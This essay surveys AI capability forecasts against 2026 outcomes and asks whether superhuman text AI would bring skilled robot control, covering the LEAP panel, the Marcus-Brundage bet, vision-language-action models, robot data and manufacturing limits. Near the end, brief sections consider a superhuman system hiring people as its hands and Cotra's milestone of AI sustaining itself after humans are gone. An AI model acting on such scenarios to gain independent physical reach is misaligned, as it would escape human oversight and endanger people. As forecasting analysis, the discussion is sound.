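Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the first results from LEAP, a panel of 339 experts that included highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with outcomes that Todd and the Institute report. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days.

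| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Experts in 2025: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts in 2025: 60% chance by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | Experts in spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
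| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The experts in the Millennium Prize forecast put the chance of the event by 2040 at 60%, so they thought it more likely than not, but the date surprised them. If the chance had been the same in each of the 15 years, it would have been about 6% a year, since 0.94¹⁵ ≈ 0.4. Agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem about a year after the panel began. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2040 below 30%, and another quarter put it above 81%.

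The METR forecast became outdated even sooner. When the survey opened, the longest task that a model could do 80% of the time was 1.5 hours long. The forecast rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year would have meant doubling about every seven months. Three days before the survey closed, METR published its result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which showed that most of that rise had already happened.

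Earlier that April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate, 1.5 hours would become five or six hours by the end of the year. In October, Todd thought his forecast of six hours was on track.

The experts' median date for eight-hour tasks was 2030, though even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubled only every seven months, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. They seem to have expected progress to slow sharply. The superforecasters chose 2028, which is closer to the trend.

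Todd, a writer on AI who also forecasts for the panel, admits to similar mistakes. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one. Todd had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Scores that seem stuck near zero may therefore be only a few doublings from high ones.

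Some forecasts were fairly accurate, and others predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project found that its volunteers' combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, though too low on revenue. The same organisation published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

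### What the misses imply about 2050

The panel's past errors may not show how far off its date for AGI is, because the size of the error may vary by kind of work. The experts were furthest off in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. The date for AGI depends on the slowest non-physical occupation, and few of the forecasts that have come due concern jobs like nursing management or wedding planning. The experts chose 2050 when it was 24 years away, so if all progress turned out to be twice as fast as they expected, AGI would arrive in about 2038.

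The misses are also not independent. Higher scores in mathematics, longer software tasks and higher revenue could all result from the same improvement in models, so four such misses may reflect one mistake about the general pace of progress.

Forecasters' accuracy over a year may also be weak evidence of their accuracy over decades. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about whether systems with high scores will be able to do whole jobs.

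Still, the misses are a reason to give more weight to earlier dates than the panel did, especially for text-only work that is easy to check. The 2050 forecast also predates the proofs of September and November 2026. Over the nine months to the spring, the panel's experts had already slightly raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The Institute has yet to publish how much the later results have moved the date for AGI.

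### People who expect it within a few years

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2028 target covers only one profession, so reaching it would not satisfy the locked-room definition, but it could bring the date closer if the automated researchers then improved AI's performance in other fields.

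Companies use their targets to attract investors and staff, so the targets are not neutral forecasts. Todd nevertheless found that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and that developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for OpenAI's target, which was 18 months away, the automated researcher would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031. This calculation applies a rough rule well beyond the period it came from.

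In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that 91% of the employees who responded to its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. Employees see unreleased models and know more about what is coming, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. A single Nobel-level discovery is also a much lower threshold than expert performance in every field.

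The AI Futures Project gives some of the earliest dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. For that, they require AI to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks, a higher standard than the locked-room definition.

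Their main evidence is a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Several simple extrapolations then gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. One extended a graph of how much of its research Anthropic had automated.

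The extrapolations warrant caution because they extend a short period of unusually fast progress, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Even with its most aggressive settings, the model that Lifland and colleagues had used less than three months earlier gave under a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They reasonably take this as evidence that AI will arrive sooner, but it is also a reason to trust the model less.

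Other people changed their forecasts after the same METR report. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while many others remain sceptical. Because these forecasts share a source, they would probably all move later if METR's estimate proved too high.

### People who expect a longer wait

Some sceptics put the chance of AGI by 2032 below one in a thousand. They argue that language models need far more examples than people do to learn something new, and cope badly with situations unlike anything in their training. Real jobs constantly produce such situations. They also distrust benchmarks, which consist mostly of tasks that a program can mark.

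The point about benchmarks is strong and applies to most of the forecasts in the table. The argument about learning is weaker for the locked-room definition, which does not limit how much a system reads before being tested. A fast, cheap system may also make up for slow learning by reading everything on a subject and trying thousands of approaches, as agents did with Navier-Stokes. That works less well when there is only one chance, as when a manager handles a dispute. But a probability below one in a thousand requires near certainty that no new method will fix these weaknesses within six years, and the record of recent forecasts does not justify that much confidence.

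Economists are less dismissive. The average economist surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) gave a 61.4% chance of "moderate" or "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The remaining 38.6% went to a "slow" scenario, in which AI is mainly an assistant but can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a day.

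Karger and colleagues told respondents to judge what AI could do, not how widely people would use it, because regulation and habit can delay adoption for years. The same person can therefore forecast much later dates for effects on jobs or economic growth than for AI's abilities.

### The Marcus-Brundage bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, turned their disagreement into a bet. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, listed ten tasks and agreed that Brundage would win if AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

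1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Read new novels and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
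6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre.
10. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

The AI must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the result would not depend on advances in hardware.

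If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident of winning (20/22) for the bet to be worthwhile on money alone. They warn readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds.

A panel of judges will decide, and can take months. The ten tasks can't require ten completely separate systems, but modest tailoring is allowed, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. A task can also count if AI could clearly do it but nobody has tried.

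The bet is still open in December 2026, with more than a year to go, and Marcus has not changed his position. Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü* reports that he told a Dubai conference that month that AGI would not arrive in 2027, because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding. But Marcus has underestimated AI before. Todd notes that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

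Results from 2026 have improved Brundage's chances on some tasks. Models can now write very long proofs in Lean, which is close to the tenth task, although the agreed test requires success on 20 papers out of 20 from different areas of mathematics. The judges may have to decide whether a famous theorem counts as a scientific discovery, and whether the people who guided the AI did too much of the work. Verdicts on the books and screenplays depend even more on the judges' taste. If Brundage loses on both of those tasks, AI must succeed at all eight of the others, including the Nobel-calibre discovery.

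Brundage could lose his bet even if a system met the locked-room definition, because films and most video games require sight, and a writer can be better than 90% of professionals without coming close to a Pulitzer Prize.

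## Whether skilled control of robots would follow

Marcus and Brundage left cooking and other physical tasks out of their bet so that robot hardware would not decide the result. The embodiment claim is that a system superhuman at text would lead to skilled control of physical bodies, so it can't avoid hardware. It raises three questions: whether a machine needs a body to become highly capable, whether a system that excels at text would soon control bodies well, and whether there would be enough bodies for it to control.

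### Whether a machine needs a body to think

Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on having a body that senses and acts. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, which a system that only relates words to other words has never done. On a strong version of this view, such a system could never become very competent with physics, tools or people, because its words would not refer to anything it had encountered. Evolutionary history provides some support for this view, since animals moved around and caught food for hundreds of millions of years before any used language.

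The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes Turing as writing in 1948 that a sure way to build an intelligent machine was to replace all the parts of a man with machinery. The machine should then "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself. Turing decided this was too hard for the technology of the time.

Brooks admits in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that language models became fluent without any experience of the world beyond language, which almost nobody had expected. Systems built on such models have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, so the strong version of embodied cognition is wrong about at least some of the hardest locked-room tasks.

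A defender could reply that the models rely on bodies indirectly, because the people who wrote the training text had bodies. That is true, but it means a machine can get much of what it needs second-hand. (Many current models also learn from images, so their record isn't purely a test of learning from text.) The defender can still make the weaker claim that some knowledge never gets written down. The robotics company Physical Intelligence, in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), points out that nobody posts detailed instructions online for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and no one can put it into words.

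### Why easy things are hard for machines

Moravec's paradox still applies to language models, which can solve olympiad mathematics problems but can't write down the answer with a pencil.

The usual explanation is evolutionary. Our ancestors had to climb, grasp and throw every day, so natural selection made us very good at these things, and we barely notice doing them. Hardly any of our ancestors needed calculus, so we find it difficult and have to work through it in explicit steps. Those steps are easy to program, but nobody can program a skill they have no conscious access to.

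Physical Intelligence adds that machine learning can replace programming if there is enough data, so the paradox now mostly reflects a shortage of data on physical skills. If so, the limit isn't permanent, but mastering text doesn't automatically bring physical skill. Physical Intelligence trained an ordinary vision-language model, which takes in text and images, on a set of household tasks, and it completed none of them. A model that had already learned from many other robot tasks succeeded 52% of the time.

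### From pictures and words to motor commands

That second model was a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces commands for a robot's motors. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent one from Physical Intelligence. Its developers built it in stages:

1. They started with Gemma 3, a Google model with four billion weights that had already learned from text and images. It could recognise a teapot, for example, but had never moved one.
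2. People operated robots by remote control while software recorded the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands. The developers added recordings of robots acting on their own, including failures, and videos of people doing tasks.
3. They labelled the recordings with the instruction, the speed, any mistakes and a quality score from 1 to 5. The model could then learn from clumsy attempts without copying them, because users ask it for quality 5.
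4. They attached an "action expert", a smaller network with 860 million weights, which turns the larger model's internal representation of the scene into a short sequence of movements.
5. For some tasks, including making espresso, they used recordings from earlier models that had practised on real robots by reinforcement learning.

The action expert can't simply learn the average of the demonstrations. If half the operators reached to the left of a cup and half to the right, the average movement would go straight into it. Many robot models avoid this with a method called flow matching. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, write it as

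A^τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA

where A is the command that the operator gave, ε is a random number, and τ runs from 0 to 1. As τ increases, the mixture A^τ changes from pure noise into the correct command. The network sees the mixture, the value of τ and the scene, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the command.

Suppose the correct command for one joint is 0.8 and the random number is −0.4. The network should predict the distance between them, 1.2. When the robot is working, nobody knows the correct command, so the software starts from a random number and takes four steps, each a quarter of the predicted distance. Starting from −0.4, it would move to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and then 0.8. In the cup example, some starting numbers would lead to the left and others to the right, but few would lead into the cup.

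Robots can also practise in simulation, where they can fall over thousands of times without breaking anything. Simulated friction and lighting never quite match the real thing, but *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) reports that experience from a simulation helped a real robot press an elevator button. The simulated experience reduced the average time by about half, although the experiment had only 12 real trials.

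### The shortage of robot data

Text is far more plentiful than recordings of robots. Suppose a large language model trains on 15 trillion tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute, or about 20,000 tokens an hour, would need 750 million hours to read them. A company with 100,000 hours of robot recordings would have 1/7,500 as many hours. If it hired 1,000 people to operate robots for 2,000 hours a year each, recording 750 million hours would take 375 years.

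Comparing hours is crude, because an hour of robot data includes video and thousands of joint positions, though much of it is repetitive. A robot can also learn partly from text and images. Physical Intelligence needed less than nine hours of demonstrations for most of its household tasks, because its model had already learned from those sources and from other robots.

Making a robot reliable in unfamiliar places takes much more data. The roboticist Benjie Holson estimates in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that each step towards generality needs about ten times as much. A skill that needs nine hours of data would need 90 hours to work on a different table, and perhaps 900 to work in a different house too.

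Working robots could close the gap by recording what they do. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would produce 750 million hours of recordings in about ten years, and a fleet of a million would do it in about five weeks. But customers won't buy a million robots that are not yet useful, so the data may arrive slowly at first.

### Whether better general models make better robots

If general knowledge helps with movement, a stronger vision-language model should produce a better robot from the same demonstrations. Yu and colleagues tested this by connecting vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion weights to the same kind of action network. They trained only the action network and its connections.

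The largest model learned from much less data. On one set of simulated tabletop tasks, it succeeded 87.8% of the time after ten demonstrations per task, while a model with two billion weights reached 85.6% after 50. When the researchers changed the objects and scenes, the largest model succeeded 45.1% of the time and the best smaller one 31.3%.

Size alone doesn't explain these results. One model with 32 billion weights did worse in the changed scenes than a two-billion-weight model from the same family (22.8% against 29.3%). The largest model came from a different developer and received more than twice as many input tokens per observation. The results are better evidence that a strong general model helps than that skill rises smoothly with size.

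Yu and colleagues also had a real two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one hand to the other and plug it in. The robot succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with the largest model and 4 of 10 with the small one. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time. Another small model, trained on large amounts of robot data, succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, so the robot data made up for most of the difference in general ability. When the researchers moved the charger or the socket, the largest model succeeded in only 8 of 15 trials.

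GPT-6 Astra is a more direct test, because researchers can let it control a robot without training it on the task. According to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), it outperformed existing methods by wide margins, partly because it detected failed actions and tried something else. It did poorly when it had to set the angle of each joint, and better when it specified where the gripper should go. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that the model could also use touch readings to correct its movements.

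However, GPT-6 Astra is very slow at controlling robots. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), it took about two and three-quarter hours to control 30 seconds of a simulated robot's walking, using 250 calls that averaged almost 40 seconds each. The simulation was paused during each call, which isn't possible with a real robot halfway through a step. The model was also weak at controlling fingers directly, because it had trouble coordinating several points of contact.

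A general model can plan a task and leave the arm's movements to a small, fast model. Galbot Team found that this combination succeeded on 48% of one set of manipulation tasks. A general model can also write a program to control the robot. Astra did this without being asked in the elevator-button experiments, where its short program used camera images to guide the robot. Writing programs is a locked-room task, so it is probably the most direct route from superhuman text ability to physical skill.

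### Household tasks and robot races

In September 2025 Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a challenge for robots with 15 household tasks, including opening a door with a key, turning a sock inside out and cleaning a greasy pan. Holson expected the hardest to take a year or more, but the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 within months.

Its robots had simple two-fingered grippers that didn't fit inside a dress shirt's sleeve, so they couldn't turn it the right way out. They could peel an orange only with a tool that the rules did not allow. Their average success rate of 52% is also low for housework. A robot that attempted five such tasks in a row would complete all five about 4% of the time (0.52⁵ ≈ 0.04).

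The company's next model attempted tasks that were not in its training data. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when someone told a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers later trained a planner on those spoken instructions, which let the robot work with much less help.

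The same model folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms that it had no folding data for. It succeeded as often as expert operators who were controlling those arms remotely for the first time. This is impressive, but the experts would have done far better with their own hands.

| Task | System | Setting | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holson's household tasks | Physical Intelligence, December 2025 | Real robots | 52% on average | Under nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks |
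| Loading an air fryer | π0.7, April 2026 | Real robot | Partly done | One instruction |
| Folding T-shirts on unfamiliar arms | π0.7, April 2026 | Real robot | Equal to experts' first attempts by remote control | No folding demonstrations on those arms |
| Kitchen tasks | GPT-6 Astra with a learned controller, September 2026 | Simulation | 38.7% | Training data for the controller |
| Plugging in a charger | ScaleVLA, November 2026 | Real robot | 9 of 10, or 8 of 15 after objects moved | Demonstrations of the task |

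Robots have progressed faster at sport. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the winner ran 100 metres in under nine seconds, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). Usain Bolt's record is 9.58 seconds, and the winning robot in 2025 took more than 20 seconds. SBS reported that robots had trouble braking and slammed into a thick mat beyond the finish line. Sprinting in a straight line depends mostly on power and balance and doesn't require handling objects or adapting to an unfamiliar room, so a superhuman time is weak evidence that the same machine could make a bed. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, likewise thinks some of the more mundane events gave more insight into how robots will help people.

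### What superhuman researchers could speed up

Superhuman text ability might lead to skilled control of robots indirectly, because a system that had it could do robotics research. Most of that work is designing models, writing simulators, sorting data and planning experiments, which can all be done without physical access to a robot. AI already chooses some machine-learning experiments better than human experts do. Thousands of copies of the system could work on robot control at once, and any software improvement could reach every compatible robot the same day.

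This is a strong argument for faster progress, but someone still has to build and test the robots. Suppose an engineer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a robot fails to plug in a charger less than once in 1,000 attempts. The robot must succeed about 3,000 times in a row, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. ScaleVLA typically took 114 seconds per attempt, so at that speed the test would take one robot 95 hours, or 100 robots an hour. A superhuman researcher with a large laboratory could therefore run many such tests in a week.

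Testing how robots wear out is harder to speed up. Brooks reports that one of his company's Sawyer robots had worked for 35,236 hours when its factory shut it down, which is four years of continuous use. Engineers can strain a part to make it fail sooner, but they can't be sure it will fail the same way in ordinary use. New hardware also takes time to manufacture, so superhuman researchers would probably improve robot software much faster than robot hands.

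### Brooks's objections on touch and dexterity

Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992 and co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. In July 2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around almost any ordinary home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. Brooks added that no one had reliably demonstrated even one of the main tasks of physical care for the elderly, such as helping a person out of bed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) had predicted that deployed robots' dexterity would remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036.

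Brooks makes the full argument in a 2025 essay, which begins with touch. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In one experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the rest of her hand. Brooks concludes that robots can't become dexterous by watching videos, because videos leave out touch, the most important information.

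Brooks also disputes the comparison with language models. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record and transmit them. No one has an equally good way to record touch. He thinks developers are also training robots to do the wrong thing, because most models go straight from sensor readings to the next movement, while a person seems to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

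Holson's challenge is the best available test of this argument, because Brooks used those 15 tasks to illustrate what robots couldn't do. Physical Intelligence completed most of them within months, without force sensors. Holson had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force, but cameras on the robots' wrists apparently supplied enough information, for example by showing bread give way when a knife pressed on it.

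A reader of Brooks's essay made a similar point by comparing touch with language. The reader argued that language models mastered words without access to the things they refer to, which sceptics had said was impossible, and that enough visual data might similarly make up for a lack of touch. The reader admitted that nobody has recordings of physical skill on the scale of the internet, and that a robot's mistakes can do more damage than a chatbot's.

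Brooks makes a good case that touch is needed for tasks a camera can't see, such as reaching into a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds down a job, but Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. Touch seems necessary for some physical work, but for much less of it than Brooks thought in 2025.

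His criticism of how robots learn also applies less to the newest models. π0.7 has a memory and a separate planner that chooses the next step, and another model can generate a picture of how the scene should look after that step. These features give the robot something like a plan, though not a human sense of touch.

The prediction about 2036 concerns robots in use, so a laboratory result can't refute it. It also assumes that research will continue at roughly the pace Brooks has seen over 50 years. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) says that a new idea usually takes 10 to 20 years to produce a solid demonstration. When a reader suggested that AI was shortening these cycles, Brooks called this the "this time is different" mistake. But the proofs of 2026 show that AI can sometimes shorten them, at least for work that needs no equipment. The embodiment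 claim is about a world in which a machine can do a researcher's job better than most researchers, so the past pace of research is a weak guide to it.

### Building enough robots

A system that could control any robot perfectly could still control only as many robots as factories had built. Brooks says SpaceX increased the number of Falcon 9 launches by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers a very high rate for any complex technology. If factories built 100,000 capable robots in the first year and production grew by 38% a year, they would take between 18 and 19 years to build a total of 100 million. If production doubled every year, they would take ten years.

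A superhuman system could help design the factories, and car makers already build tens of millions of complicated machines a year. Growth faster than Falcon 9's is therefore quite possible. It would still depend on mines, suppliers and construction sites, where people would have to do most of the physical work until there were enough robots to do it.

Robots are also unlikely to get cheaper as quickly as computing has. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that today's machines may be about four times as large as human tasks require, so their price might eventually fall by a factor of four. Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI performance fell by a factor of 13 in a single year.

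Durability may matter more than the purchase price. If a robot costs $50,000 and lasts as long as that Sawyer did, it costs $1.42 an hour, not counting power and repairs. Even if it worked at a third of a person's speed, it would do an hour's worth of human work for $4.26. If the whole robot had to be replaced after 3,000 hours because its hands wore out, the same work would cost $50. Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

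Safety concerns could delay robots that work near people. A robot twice as tall, wide and deep as another has eight times the mass, so its limbs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized walking robot. A two-legged robot may fall on someone when its motors lose power, so an emergency stop button doesn't solve the problem. Putting robots on wheels or behind barriers is sensible in a warehouse, but a robot that helps people out of bed can't work behind a barrier.

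Self-driving cars show how long reliability can take. Holson notes that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. The newest models only just became widely available to outside developers, when Physical Intelligence opened a test version of its service in October 2026.

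### People as the system's hands

Until there are enough robots, people could do the physical work by following written instructions, as David Nott did in the Congo. Waymo already does something similar when a passenger leaves a car door open, paying someone around $20 through an app to close it. When a car gets stuck, other people look at its camera images and tell it what to do.

A superhuman system with money could hire people in the same way to build a laboratory or repair a power line. It could give an inexperienced worker better instructions than most supervisors could, especially if the worker wore a camera. This would greatly extend what the system could get done, but it wouldn't give the system its own physical skill. The worker's manual skill would still limit the work, and some jobs take years to learn however good the instructions are.

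Such arrangements can also fail when many machines need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and often sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

### AI that could do without people

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts the risks of advanced AI, proposes self-sufficiency as a stricter milestone in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI would be self-sufficient if AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

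To keep running, AI systems would have to use robots to maintain the buildings, power supply and chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. They would also need to find new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran out.

This milestone is stricter than the embodiment claim because it depends on how widely people have deployed AI as well as on what AI can do. A system might be able to run a power station through robots but still not meet the milestone because people were running every power station. The milestone is easier in another respect, because robots would not need to fold laundry or lift patients in a world without humans. Purpose-built machines could do much of the remaining work, although repairs in awkward places would still need something like hands.

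In January 2026 Cotra thought that AI might reach self-sufficiency within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their operations quickly once they can, and expects regulation and habit to delay this by no more than a couple of years. That seems plausible for AI laboratories but less so for mines and power stations, where equipment lasts for decades and a mistake can kill people.

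### Forecasts for robots

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that robots will be able to maintain an entire industrial system by early 2036, while Brooks expects their dexterity to be pathetic even after that. Both predictions could come true only if specialised machines need very little dexterity. Others expected quicker progress than Brooks did. Scientific American reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, for example, called the problem "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025.

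The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys give only indirect evidence. Their median date for AGI, 2050, covers only non-physical work. Their "rapid" scenario for 2030 covers both cognitive and physical tasks and includes robots, but the 23% the panel gave it was not a probability.

The scenario also combines cognitive and physical abilities, which may arrive years apart. It would not fit the view of someone who expects AI to surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks by 2030 but to remain clumsy with objects. For the embodiment claim, it would be more useful to have survey respondents estimate how many years after the locked-room threshold robots will match skilled workers at physical tasks and, separately, when factories will have built a million of these robots.
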